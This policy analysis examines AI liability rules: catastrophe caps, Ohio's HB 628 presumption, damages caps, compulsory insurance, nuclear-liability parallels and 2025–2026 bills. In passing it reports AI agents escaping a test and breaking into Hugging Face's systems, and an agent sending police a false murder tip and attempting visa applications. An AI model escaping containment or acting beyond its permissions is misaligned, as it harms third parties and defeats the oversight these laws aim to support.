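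A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September after the Hugging Face hack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order to prevent more hacking by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The eight states that sued in October also cited the breach, and Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. California filed its own suit in November, which OpenAI said "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

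Liability for routine AI injuries is uncertain even without a catastrophe statute. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* explains that if an AI agent breached a company's systems, the company would probably sue for negligence. It might also sue under the federal anti-hacking law, but that law requires intent, and no court has decided how to judge intent when no person directed the program's actions. A new California law prevents companies from blaming the AI system itself, though they can still argue that their own conduct did not cause the injury.

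Whether a catastrophe statute would cover the breach depends on the trigger:

- A $1 billion threshold would probably leave it to ordinary law.
- The Future of Life Institute's bill would cover it only if a court found significant disruption of critical infrastructure or of another vital asset. No dollar minimum applies to that part of the definition, so lawyers could argue about it.
- Trout's 2024 plan for capped liability includes near misses, and an AI system that escapes a test and breaks into another company is a plausible example.

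A trigger based on the type of technical failure would cause another dispute. Delangue calls the breach the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, but some security researchers blame OpenAI for setting up the test environment badly. If the statute covered only loss of control over an AI system, the parties might spend years arguing about which description was right.

If the near-miss trigger applied and Hugging Face had lost $100 million, a $15 billion cap would not reduce its compensation. But exclusive liability would prevent it from suing anyone except OpenAI. It could not sue the supplier of the software whose flaw let the models reach the internet. The law group could also lose its case if the statute made compensation the only remedy, because the group is asking a judge to prevent future harm. A savings clause for bodily injury would help neither of them, so the clause would also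 have to cover property damage, court orders and enforcement by states.

### Ohio's limit on ordinary claims

A law can restrict recovery for routine injuries even if it sets no cap and doesn't require a catastrophe. Ohio's *H. B. No. 628* would let the state attorney general license private organizations to check whether AI systems adequately control particular risks. If a licensed organization had verified a system, courts would presume that a defendant was not liable for injuries or property damage arising from those risks.

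The presumption requires no minimum loss, so it could apply to one burned child or to all 12,000 heater victims. Because it is also not limited to developers, a hospital or heating company that used a verified system could apparently rely on it.

A plaintiff could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one civil cases normally use. She would have to prove that the defendant did at least one of the following, and that it caused her injury:

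- acted recklessly or with intent
- misled the organization that verified the system
- broke a promise or condition connected with the verification
- failed to report new risks or other required information
- ignored a correction that the organization had ordered

The list does not include ordinary carelessness or defective design. If the smart speaker had passed its verification, the burned child's family would lose unless they could prove one of the listed kinds of misconduct, even if they could prove that a careful company would have filtered out the dangerous stunt. The presumption therefore works much like an immunity for a company that was merely careless.

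The attorney general must generally revoke an organization's license if a system it verified causes a serious injury of the kind it was supposed to prevent. But the presumption depends on whether the system was verified when the plaintiff was hurt, so the first victims could expose a failure in the verification and still have to overcome the presumption it created.

Supporters can argue that the protection would encourage companies to submit to checks they might otherwise avoid. Verification is voluntary, and companies may seek it for the liability protection, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note*. Licensed organizations would have to keep monitoring the systems they had verified and withdraw approval from companies that ignored their requirements. If they did this well, there would be fewer injuries, but the bill creates no fund for the people who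 were still hurt.

Representative Ty Mathews introduced Ohio's House Bill 628 in December 2025, according to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026). A House committee held three hearings on it in March 2026, and *House Bill 628* (Ohio House of Representatives) listed no later ones as of September 1.

Applied to the heater victims, the three bills give very different results:

| | Institute's catastrophe bill | Institute's product liability bill | Ohio House Bill 628 |
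|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 500 substantial injuries within 12 months, among other tests | Harm of any size from a defective advanced model | Harm of any size from a risk covered by verification |
| What a victim must prove | The developer's model caused the harm | The model was defective and caused the harm | An ordinary claim, plus listed misconduct that caused the harm |
| Claims against the installer | Ordinary law | Jointly and severally liable if its conduct helped cause the harm | Apparently subject to the same presumption |
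| Existing claims | Preserved | Preserved | Available, but subject to the presumption |
| Cap or pool | None | None | None |
| Most a victim could collect | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000, or nothing if the presumption stands |

Even the worst version of the capped scheme paid each heater victim $53,800. Under the Ohio bill, victims of a careless company with a verified system might collect nothing, even though the company could afford to pay them all.

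### What a savings clause would have to preserve

Both of the institute's bills state that they add to existing law. The catastrophe bill "does not limit or preclude any claim or remedy" otherwise available under state law, and its examples include negligence, product liability and fraud.

The product liability bill would also help people with ordinary injuries in some practical ways. It would settle the dispute in the ChatGPT cases by treating an advanced model as a product even when a company provides it as an online service. Developers would have to keep safety records for at least six years, and a court could infer that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. Following a regulation or industry standard would not by itself be a defense, which is nearly the opposite of Ohio's approach.

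But these clauses only prevent the bills themselves from taking away existing claims. Congress could still pass a national cap that overrode state law. That statute would need its own savings clause, and the institute's wording, written for bills without a cap, would not be precise enough, because lawyers could still disagree about whether a preserved negligence claim counted toward the $15 billion.

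An adequate clause would separately preserve the heater victims' claims under state law, the full amount of their awards, their right to sue the installer, and their right to seek punitive damages. If it omitted any of these, a victim could have a claim that looks intact but pays much less.

### Who loses when the law limits each award

A statute that capped each person's award would harm a different group. The best evidence comes from medical malpractice law, because many states have capped non-economic damages for decades.

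In 1975, California capped noneconomic damages in medical malpractice cases at $250,000. In *Are Damages Caps Regressive?* (2004), Studdert, Yang and Mello examined large jury awards that the cap had reduced. The average dollar reduction was about seven times as large for the gravest injuries as for minor ones. People whose main losses were pain and disfigurement lost the largest share of their awards.

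Families of patients who died were also more likely to have their awards cut. Pace, Golinelli and Zakaras (2004), in *Capping Non-Economic Awards in Medical Malpractice Trials*, studied 257 California verdicts for plaintiffs from 1995 to 1999. The state's cap on non-economic damages reduced 58 percent of awards for deaths, compared with 41 percent of awards for injuries. A death can bring lower medical bills than a lifelong disability, so a larger share of the award is non-economic.

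Comparing a damages cap with jury verdicts overstates how much the cap reduces payments, since most cases settle and defendants often pay less than a jury awards. Hyman, Black and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating the Effect of Damages Caps in Medical Malpractice Cases*, estimated that Texas's 2003 cap would have reduced average payments on earlier claims by 27 percent in cases that plaintiffs won at trial and by 18 percent in settled cases. People without jobs and the families of patients who had died would have lost a larger share than others.

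The same limit would affect AI injuries unevenly. A $250,000 cap on non-economic damages would not reduce awards to the heater victims, whose losses total only $150,000 each. The burned child would receive $1.25 million, the same as under the vaccine program's limit. The parents of a teenager who died after using a chatbot might have $50,000 in funeral and medical costs and $2.95 million in non-economic losses. They would receive $300,000, a tenth of their losses, even if no one else had been harmed.

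## Whether a cap weakens developers' reasons to take care

A liability cap weakens a company's reasons to take care if the cap is lower than what the company could pay. A higher cap by itself changes nothing, because bankruptcy already limits the company's losses. Supporters of a high cap want to combine it with compulsory insurance, so that developers pay annual premiums to cover disasters they could not pay for afterward. The insurance makes developers more careful only if safer developers pay lower premiums.

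### How a company decides what to spend on safety

In the standard economic model, a company chooses the amount of safety spending that minimizes its expected costs:

x + p(x) × min(L, A, K)

- **x** is what the company spends on safety in a year.
- **p(x)** is the chance of a disaster that year, which falls as spending rises.
- **L** is the loss the disaster would cause.
- **A** is the company's assets.
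- **K** is the liability cap.

The most a company can lose is the loss it causes, its assets or the liability cap, whichever is smallest. It keeps adding precautions until another dollar of spending would save less than a dollar of expected payments. The public bears the whole loss, so a company tends to spend too little on precautions when its assets or the cap are less than that loss.

Suppose a safety measure costs the $20 billion company $300 million a year and cuts the annual chance of the $200 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The measure reduces the public's expected loss by $1 billion a year but the company's by only $100 million, so the company does not buy it. A company would need at least $60 billion at stake to break even.

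Now suppose the law caps liability at $100 billion and requires the company to insure all of it. The insurer expects to pay $1 billion a year without the measure and $500 million with it. If the premium reflects that difference, the measure saves the company $500 million a year and is worth buying.

| Company and rule | Annual saving from the measure | Worth $300 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion company, no cap or insurance | $100 million | No |
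| The same company with a $15 billion cap | $75 million | No |
| The same company with a $100 billion cap, fully insured, premium tracks risk | $500 million | Yes |
| The same company with a $100 billion cap, fully insured, flat premium | Nothing | No |
| $131 billion company, no cap or insurance | $655 million | Yes |
| The same company with a $20 billion cap | $100 million | No |

A flat premium gives the company less reason to be careful than having no insurance, because the insurer bears the loss and charges the same price whether or not the company takes care. The last two rows show the danger of a low cap. A company with as much money as Anthropic would buy the measure if it faced full liability, but not if the law limited its liability to $20 billion.

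The improvement in the third row comes from the insurance, not the cap. If the law required $100 billion of insurance and set no cap, the company would also have its own $20 billion at risk, and the measure would save it $600 million. A cap helps only if nobody would sell or buy that much insurance without it. Private insurers are unlikely to sell that much even with a cap, so the coverage would have to come largely from the industry or the government.

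Even with a $100 billion cap, developers would skip some worthwhile precautions. Suppose a second measure cost $300 million and halved the remaining risk, from 0.5 to 0.25 percent. It would reduce the public's expected losses by $500 million a year but the company's by only $250 million, less than the measure costs. In his 2024 plan for capped liability, Trout argues that raising liability beyond about $200 billion would probably not improve safety. His argument assumes that developers would run out of useful precautions by that point, but nobody has measured this.

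These figures are based on strict liability. Under negligence, a careful company owes nothing, so having $30 billion at stake would be enough reason for a company to take the measure, if courts treated it as reasonable care.

However, safety is slightly cheaper for a company facing bankruptcy, because it can spend money that would otherwise go to its victims. Trout's 2025 article notes that this effect is small for rare disasters. In the example, it reduces the real cost of the $300 million measure by about $1.5 million.

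Trout also cites studies of environmental hazards that found strong evidence that companies take less care when they cannot pay for the damage they cause, and that compulsory insurance can help.

For a routine injury, the loss is normally the smallest of the three amounts. The maker of the speaker that led to a child's burns expects to pay the full $3 million whether the cap on a catastrophe is $15 billion or $100 billion. A cap on each person's award, however, can weaken the company's reason to prevent routine injuries. Suppose a content filter costs $2 million a year and prevents one such injury a year. The company would buy it to avoid paying $3 million, but not if a $250,000 limit on non-economic damages reduced the award to $1.25 million.

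### What the nuclear cap is worth to reactor owners

Nuclear liability has had a cap since 1957, but nobody has measured directly whether it made operators less careful. Economists have instead tried to estimate how much money the cap saves operators, since a trivial saving would probably have a trivial effect. The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* defines this saving, or subsidy, as the premium for full coverage minus the premium for coverage up to the cap.

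| Estimate | Starting point | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Insurance premiums | $60 million before 1982, $22 million after the 1988 changes |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | The same method, with a corrected reading of the insurance contracts | About $2.2 million to $5.5 million after 1988 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Engineering studies of accidents | About $600,000 |

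Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy using the premiums for the first $160 million of coverage and a government estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve to estimate the likelihood of losses of every other size. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment with the same title, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

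The Congressional Budget Office calculated the subsidy from official estimates of how often a plant in Virginia might have a deadly accident and a model of the damage from a release near Philadelphia. It acknowledged that its figure might be ten times too low. The subsidy would then be $6 million, slightly above the corrected estimate from premiums, but would still add only about 1 percent to the cost of electricity from a new plant.

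These estimates vary so much because they all depend on the odds of accidents that have never happened in the United States. A premium for the first $160 million of damage contains little information about an accident costing $100 billion. Heyes later rejected both sets of premium-based figures, including his own, as "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". In *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, published by the Cato Institute (2002), he explained that the method assumes insurers know the true odds, when nobody does. He thought the subsidy might well be ten times his own estimate.

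The disagreement is wider than the number of studies suggests. When opponents of Canada's nuclear liability cap challenged it in court in the 1990s, their expert had no Canadian estimate and cited Dubin and Rothwell's estimate of $22 million.

The Price-Anderson Act's liability cap is a subsidy even if the government never has to pay victims. As Heyes argues, someone who pays your car insurance is helping you financially even if you never crash. Rothwell himself later concluded that there had been "no direct subsidy", according to Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, because the government has never had to pay victims under the Act. However, comparing the cap with full insurance overstates how much it weakens care. A utility with $5 billion in assets would not have paid for a $100 billion accident even without the Act, and would have had little reason to insure against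 one.

An estimate for AI would be even less certain. A $20 billion cap would save the company with $131 billion about $1.1 billion a year in expected payments if the annual chance of the $200 billion disaster is 1 percent, but only about $11 million if the chance is one in 10,000. The larger saving could change how a company develops its models, but the smaller one would be negligible in its accounts.

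### Why nuclear operators might be careful anyway

After a nuclear accident, the owner of the damaged reactor owes the industry pool the same amount per reactor as every other owner. The Act therefore charges a careless operator no more for the public's losses than a careful one, so any incentive to avoid the accident has to come from something other than these payments.

The operator would still lose the reactor, and Heyes expects the damage at the site and to the operator's reputation to be enormous. But he points out that these losses would be far less than the $100 billion that the worst accidents could cost the public. He concludes that a cap must reduce the incentive to prevent such accidents and leave more of their prevention to regulators.

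In the Canadian case, an internal memo from Ontario Hydro showed that the utility had some discretion over safety even under regulation and looked for ways to avoid the cost of improvements. The economist Ralph Winter testified that the cap made an accident more likely, but he could not say whether the increase was 13 percent or 35 percent.

Heyes suggests that governments wanting to support nuclear power should simply give companies money. A cash grant would not change what an operator stands to lose in an accident, so it would leave the incentive for safety intact.

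The government set its indemnity fees by reactor size, so they did not replace the lost incentive to take care. Trout notes that the only precaution the fees could have encouraged was building a smaller reactor.

Private insurers charge according to risk. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge to the premium when it finds problems. Trout reports that the insurer's ratings correlate with the NRC's assessments of the same plants. But a site with one reactor pays only about $1.1 million a year for this coverage, so avoiding even a doubled premium would not save enough to pay for much safety equipment. The inspections probably improve safety more by uncovering problems than by changing the premium.

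Reactor owners also have reasons to watch one another, since an accident at any plant could cost each of them up to $166 million per reactor. They also share the risk in the first layer of insurance, because their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reinsures part of it. In 2019 the mutual took on 27.1 percent of the liability under each policy, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, or about $122 million of the $450 million limit at the time.

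The mutual's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an inspection body that also spreads good practices, and companies lend engineers to the industry's safety programs. Trout attributes the institute's success to peer pressure, the threat of government action, and what he calls shared liability, meaning that an accident anywhere would damage public trust in every plant.

Trout wrote in 2026 that serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants had fallen by more than a factor of ten, and he gave insurers much of the credit. Their contribution is hard to separate from that of the NRC, which regulated the same plants throughout. The mutual also mainly insures damage to the plants themselves, which the liability cap does not cover, so its members would have had good reason to inspect one another's reactors even if the Price-Anderson Act had not capped liability.

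The nuclear record therefore shows that a capped industry can become much safer, but not that the cap helped. AI developers could copy the inspections without asking for a cap. They might find the peer pressure harder to copy, because they compete for the same customers. Many utilities sell electricity in separate regions, so they lose little by helping one another.

### What cyber insurers failed to do

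The case for insuring AI developers depends heavily on whether insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that they can, because insurers have tried to do the same for cybersecurity for more than two decades and have largely failed.

Cyber insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that often missed important details, such as how a company had set up its encryption. They could not measure each customer's risk well, so they based premiums mostly on revenue or industry. A company that improved its security often paid the same premium as before. Such pricing is similar to the flat premium in the example above, which gave the $20 billion company no reason to buy the safety measure.

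Insurers also had poor evidence about which safeguards worked. Companies kept many attacks secret, and the lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes did not want investigators to record what had gone wrong, in case a plaintiff obtained the report. Attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers did not foresee the jump in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

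Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with AI, and perhaps worse ones, because experts do not agree on how to make these systems safe. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough for insurers to study. For other AI risks, they think insurers are more likely to help companies avoid liability than avoid accidents.

In a 2026 reply, Trout accepts much of this history but argues that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as logging in with more than a password. AI insurers can also test models directly.

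He adds that even a crude premium can discourage risky activity. If an insurer charges by how widely a developer deploys its models, halving deployment roughly halves the premium. The premium gives the developer no reason to make its remaining deployment safer, but it makes rapid expansion more expensive. This is a fair point, though a tax on deployment would have the same effect.

Trout's best historical example is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. But insurers could soon see which precautions worked because workplace injuries were frequent, and they would have no such feedback on a disaster that had never happened.

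Both sides support laws that make AI companies disclose incidents and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer California's 2025 transparency law to new liability rules, although it limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. Trout thinks insurers need disclosure to do their job, but they are not doing much of it yet. CSIS describes them as "regulating by withdrawal", because they are excluding AI risks instead of setting safety standards.

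### Trout's case for insuring only catastrophes

Trout (2025) argues that a legal requirement to carry insurance should cover catastrophes but not routine harms. When a product injures its own users, customers can switch to a safer one, so the company has a commercial reason to take care. Strangers injured by a model that escapes during testing cannot put that pressure on the company.

Trout finds some support in studies of pollution. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies less careful, and at best made them slightly more careful. Insurance against major accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm. Insurers probably make more effort when one accident could cost them a great deal. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million receive far more attention than smaller ones.

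He compares two possible laws:

| | Broad requirement | Narrow requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Specific catastrophes |
| Coverage | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Allowed | Not allowed for catastrophes such as infrastructure failures or biological weapons |
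| Insurance from a company's own subsidiary | Allowed | Not allowed |

Trout expects the broad version to accomplish little, since the largest companies would insure themselves and insurers would exclude the worst risks. He prefers the narrow version. Private insurers would probably refuse to sell as much coverage as it requires, so he would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers cover the risk jointly if the developers did not.

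The price of a $2 billion policy alone would not change the $20 billion company's decision. If the premium exactly matched the risk, the policy would increase the company's saving from taking the $300 million measure by $10 million, to $110 million. Even if the insurer charged 10 percent of the limit, or $200 million a year, and offered to halve that in return for the measure, the total saving would be $200 million, still less than the measure's cost. To change the decision, the insurer would have to make the measure a condition of coverage.

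Trout recognizes that under negligence law, an insurer with no competitors might not want to raise safety standards. Courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does, so an insurer that covers every leading developer could limit its losses by keeping standards low. This is one reason he favors strict liability for catastrophes, under which developers would be liable even if they had met the industry's standards.

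The main advantage of the narrow version for people with routine injuries is that it leaves their claims, and the incentives those claims create, unchanged. A law that also capped or replaced ordinary claims would lose that advantage.

### Weil's case for punishing near misses

In *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, published in Noema, Gabriel Weil starts from the same judgment-proof problem as Trout but would increase liability instead of limiting it. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes.

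A simplified calculation shows how this could work. If the $20 billion company caused the $200 billion disaster, it could never pay $180 billion of the damage. At a 1 percent annual chance, that amounts to an expected loss of $1.8 billion a year. Suppose there is also a 10 percent chance each year of a near miss that causes $10 million in damage. To make the company bear the missing $1.8 billion, a court would have to award punitive damages of

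$1.8 billion ÷ 0.10 = $18 billion

for each near miss. If the $300 million safety measure halves the chance of both events, it now saves the company about $900 million in expected punitive damages and $100 million in expected payments for the disaster. The total is $1 billion, the same as the benefit to the public.

The result holds only if the measure reduces both risks. A company might instead prevent near misses without making the disaster less likely. It would still save $900 million a year, but the public would lose the warnings that near misses provide and be almost no safer. Weil acknowledged this danger in a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would have courts give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are connected, and award the extra damages only where the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also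 have reduced the large risk.

Weil also concedes that his approach can do little about catastrophes that aren't preceded by smaller incidents. If a model behaved well until it caused a disaster, courts would have had nothing to punish beforehand.

Trout also objects that such awards might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process, that near misses indicating a larger danger may be hard to identify, and that juries would be guessing at the odds. Trout adds that the signal to developers would be so unclear that they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers. The constitutional objection is serious because the $18 billion award is 1,800 times the actual damage. Trout's alternative, a government fee based on expert surveys, avoids the constitutional problem but relies on guesses about the same odds.

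Weil's approach is meant for events like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. He wrote in AI Frontiers that the causes of the break-in, weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, could also lead to a much larger disaster. A court applying his approach would have to estimate how likely that disaster was.

Weil would require AI developers to carry insurance. Weil and Arnold (2025) add that insurance will probably not work without liability, since a company that isn't liable for harm has no reason to insure against it. But Weil does not expect premiums to reflect the most extreme risks. A $200 billion disaster could bankrupt the insurer as well as the developer, so neither has much reason to worry about losses beyond what it can pay. For those risks, he would add public oversight, contributions from other developers and the punitive damages he proposes.

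A catastrophe statute could rule out that last remedy by barring punitive damages for harm from advanced models. The company would then owe only $10 million for the near miss, and the $300 million measure would again save it only about $100 million a year.

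## Why consumer advocates and supporters of catastrophe insurance disagree

Consumer advocates and supporters of catastrophe insurance worry about different victims. Consumer groups and lawyers who represent injured people want people with ordinary claims to keep the right to sue for their full losses, and they expect that any limit on that right would spread. Supporters of catastrophe insurance want money set aside in advance for victims of a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible.

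The two aims are compatible, because a compensation pool does not need a liability cap. But four bills introduced in 2025 and 2026 would have protected AI companies from lawsuits without creating a fund for victims. Those bills make it harder to persuade consumer advocates that a catastrophe scheme would be different.

### What consumer advocates want to keep

The main consumer groups and trial lawyers' associations do not appear to have taken a public position on capping liability for AI catastrophes, but their record on similar laws suggests what they would object to.

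In 1979 Public Citizen asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to declare the Three Mile Island accident extraordinary, which would have spared residents from proving negligence, and to revise its criteria for such declarations. The agency ruled in 1980 that the accident did not qualify, but it did not reject Public Citizen's petition until 2000. The dispute was over the criteria for the declaration rather than the cap on liability. An AI scheme that relaxed the burden of proof only after a similar declaration could take away people's choice of court without making their claims any easier to prove.

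Beyond Nuclear objected that Congress had extended the Price-Anderson Act, originally a temporary measure, to 2065 without a hearing.

Some trial lawyers think current law is adequate for many AI injuries. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI companies, told Axios that consumer protection and product liability law can cover much of what is needed while governments debate new rules. He said there was "complete political gridlock in Washington" and that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general", enforcing the law when officials do not. Lawyers who take a share of each award also have a financial interest in keeping these lawsuits available.

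The consumer advocates' case is strongest for ordinary injuries. The maker of the smart speaker could easily pay the burned child's $3 million, so a law that reduced her award would save the company money without making anyone else's compensation more secure. A jury could also decide what her pain was worth, whereas the vaccine program caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000.

Lawsuits can also uncover evidence, because each side has to hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath before trial, a process called discovery. This matters for AI because the developer holds most of the records of how it trained and tested a model. As the Future of Life Institute puts it, "Victims can't prove what they can't see". More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and private plaintiffs might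 also want to see those documents.

Many lawsuits end before the public learns much. Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI over her son's death settled without a ruling on who was responsible. Governments can also demand information directly. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its AI agents had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police and tried to fill out U.S. visa applications. The governments involved had learned of this only months after the incidents. The White House then ordered the leading developers to disclose any such incidents immediately, according to Kahn's *Strict liability is gaining traction* (2026). An order like this can bring out facts sooner than a lawsuit, but it doesn't let an injured person question the company.

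### What supporters of catastrophe insurance want ready

A right to full compensation is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. If a $20 billion company caused a $200 billion disaster, its victims would collect about ten cents on the dollar, however much juries awarded. Supporters of catastrophe insurance expect such shortfalls unless someone arranges the money in advance.

Some AI executives now describe losses on that scale as a near-term possibility. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the Hugging Face break-in in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kahn cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic executives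 had privately begun planning for the aftermath of a major incident. They thought the most likely incident was a cyberattack that cut off banking, internet service, power or water.

A fund could help some victims of such an attack even if the company responsible had unlimited money. Courts rarely compensate purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales during a payment outage, but a statute could require the fund to cover them.

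Insolvency can threaten ordinary claims too. Kahn reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October after agreeing to settle several families' lawsuits. A family still waiting for its money would have to share the company's assets with other creditors, so compulsory insurance would help it more than unlimited liability would.

Insurers may not share the aims of people who promote catastrophe insurance. Many are adding AI exclusions to their policies, and those that prefer to avoid the risk could oppose Trout's proposal to threaten them with compulsory joint coverage.

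### Bills that protected developers without paying victims

The four bills differ in what a company had to do for protection and in how much harm they covered:

| Bill | Protection | Harm covered |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, U.S. Senate, 2025 | Immunity for a system's errors when licensed professionals use it | Any size |
| California SB 813, 2025 | A defense for developers that a private organization has certified | Any injury or property damage |
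| Ohio House Bill 628, 2025 | A presumption against liability for systems that a private organization has verified | Any injury or property damage from a verified risk |
| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 | Immunity for developers that publish safety documents, unless they acted recklessly or intentionally | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage |

Three of the four proposals could have affected a single injured person's claim. Legislators have already proposed protection from ordinary claims, so consumer advocates do not need to predict that a catastrophe law would widen to cover them.

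The California bill relied on private certification, as Ohio's does. Haykel warns that certifying organizations would need developers as customers, so they might compete by being lenient. The state attorney general could shut down a careless organization but might lack the technical knowledge to recognize one.

Illinois SB 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed on February 4, 2026, was the only one limited to catastrophes. To qualify for liability protection, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). It could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The protection would have extended to cases in which a model helped someone create or use a biological, chemical, radiological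 or nuclear weapon, according to Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026).

Under this immunity, a developer could have owed less after injuring more people. Suppose a careless but not reckless developer releases a model whose bad medical advice seriously injures 99 people, each of whom loses $3 million. The developer owes $297 million. If the model seriously injures a 100th person, and the injuries count together, the developer owes nothing to any of them. In the $200 billion disaster, victims would receive nothing from the company under the immunity, but would receive $15 billion under a $15 billion cap.

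OpenAI supported the bill in April. According to PPC Land, a spokesperson said the company backed "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Gabriel Weil, who wants to expand developers' liability, told Munis that the bill offered near total protection in return for a very weak requirement. The law professor Anat Lior said a company's state of mind usually does not matter when highly dangerous activities cause harm, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness held developers to a very low standard.

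OpenAI changed its position in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said the company had backed the bill because it would contribute to consistent safety rules and had been silent about the liability provision, according to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). That explanation is hard to fully accept, because immunity was the main benefit the bill offered developers.

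The legislature's records on SB 3444 list no vote and end with the extension of a committee deadline to April 24. Lawmakers instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed. It requires leading developers to publish plans for severe risks and undergo annual independent audits, according to Perlo's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

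The outcome partly supports both sides. A major developer backed immunity for catastrophes, which is what consumer advocates fear. But public criticism led it to withdraw that support within about a month, so such protection is not inevitable.

### What Bessent refused and what the companies had requested

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026 that the government should not give AI companies "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for". He said holding creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety. In a CNBC interview reported on September 22, he repeated that the government would not provide a "liability shield", according to Pringle's *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff* (2026).

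Bessent described the companies as offering to slow down in exchange for a waiver of liability. His description resembles Amodei's essay, published days earlier, but Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between companies, as Bracken notes in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* (2026). Competitors that agree to limit their products can violate antitrust law. An antitrust waiver would let developers discuss a slowdown without affecting an injured person's right to sue them.

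Some senators had separately tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defense bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). That exemption was not a liability shield either. The closest public match to Bessent's description was OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, though OpenAI had disavowed the bill's liability provision four months before he testified. Companies may have made other requests in private, but neither Bracken nor Pringle reports any.

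An antitrust exemption could still affect lawsuits indirectly. If developers agreed on weak safety standards, a company could point to those standards as the industry norm when an injured person accused it of negligence.

Bessent's refusal protects victims from an immunity like the one in SB 3444, but it does not give them any more money after the $200 billion disaster. Liability alone also gives the $20 billion company too little reason to prevent a loss ten times its size. Bessent also rejected the idea that the government would take responsibility in the companies' place, but a government backstop need not release the company from liability. The government could take everything the company had and pay only the remaining damages.

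The federal government already provides a backstop for terrorism insurance. Congress has also paid disaster victims without having promised to, including after the Texas City explosion and the Teton Dam collapse. If Congress would do the same after an AI disaster, refusing a backstop now would mainly spare developers from paying for that protection in advance.

### Anthropic's $1 billion threshold

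In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill's $1 billion figure is part of the test for blocking a model, not a liability cap. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

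The threshold limits the government's power before an accident but not what a company owes afterward, so a developer that caused $5 billion of damage could owe more than $1 billion.

Safety advocates objected to how difficult it would be to stop a dangerous model under Anthropic's draft AI bill. A federal judge would have to approve the decision (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

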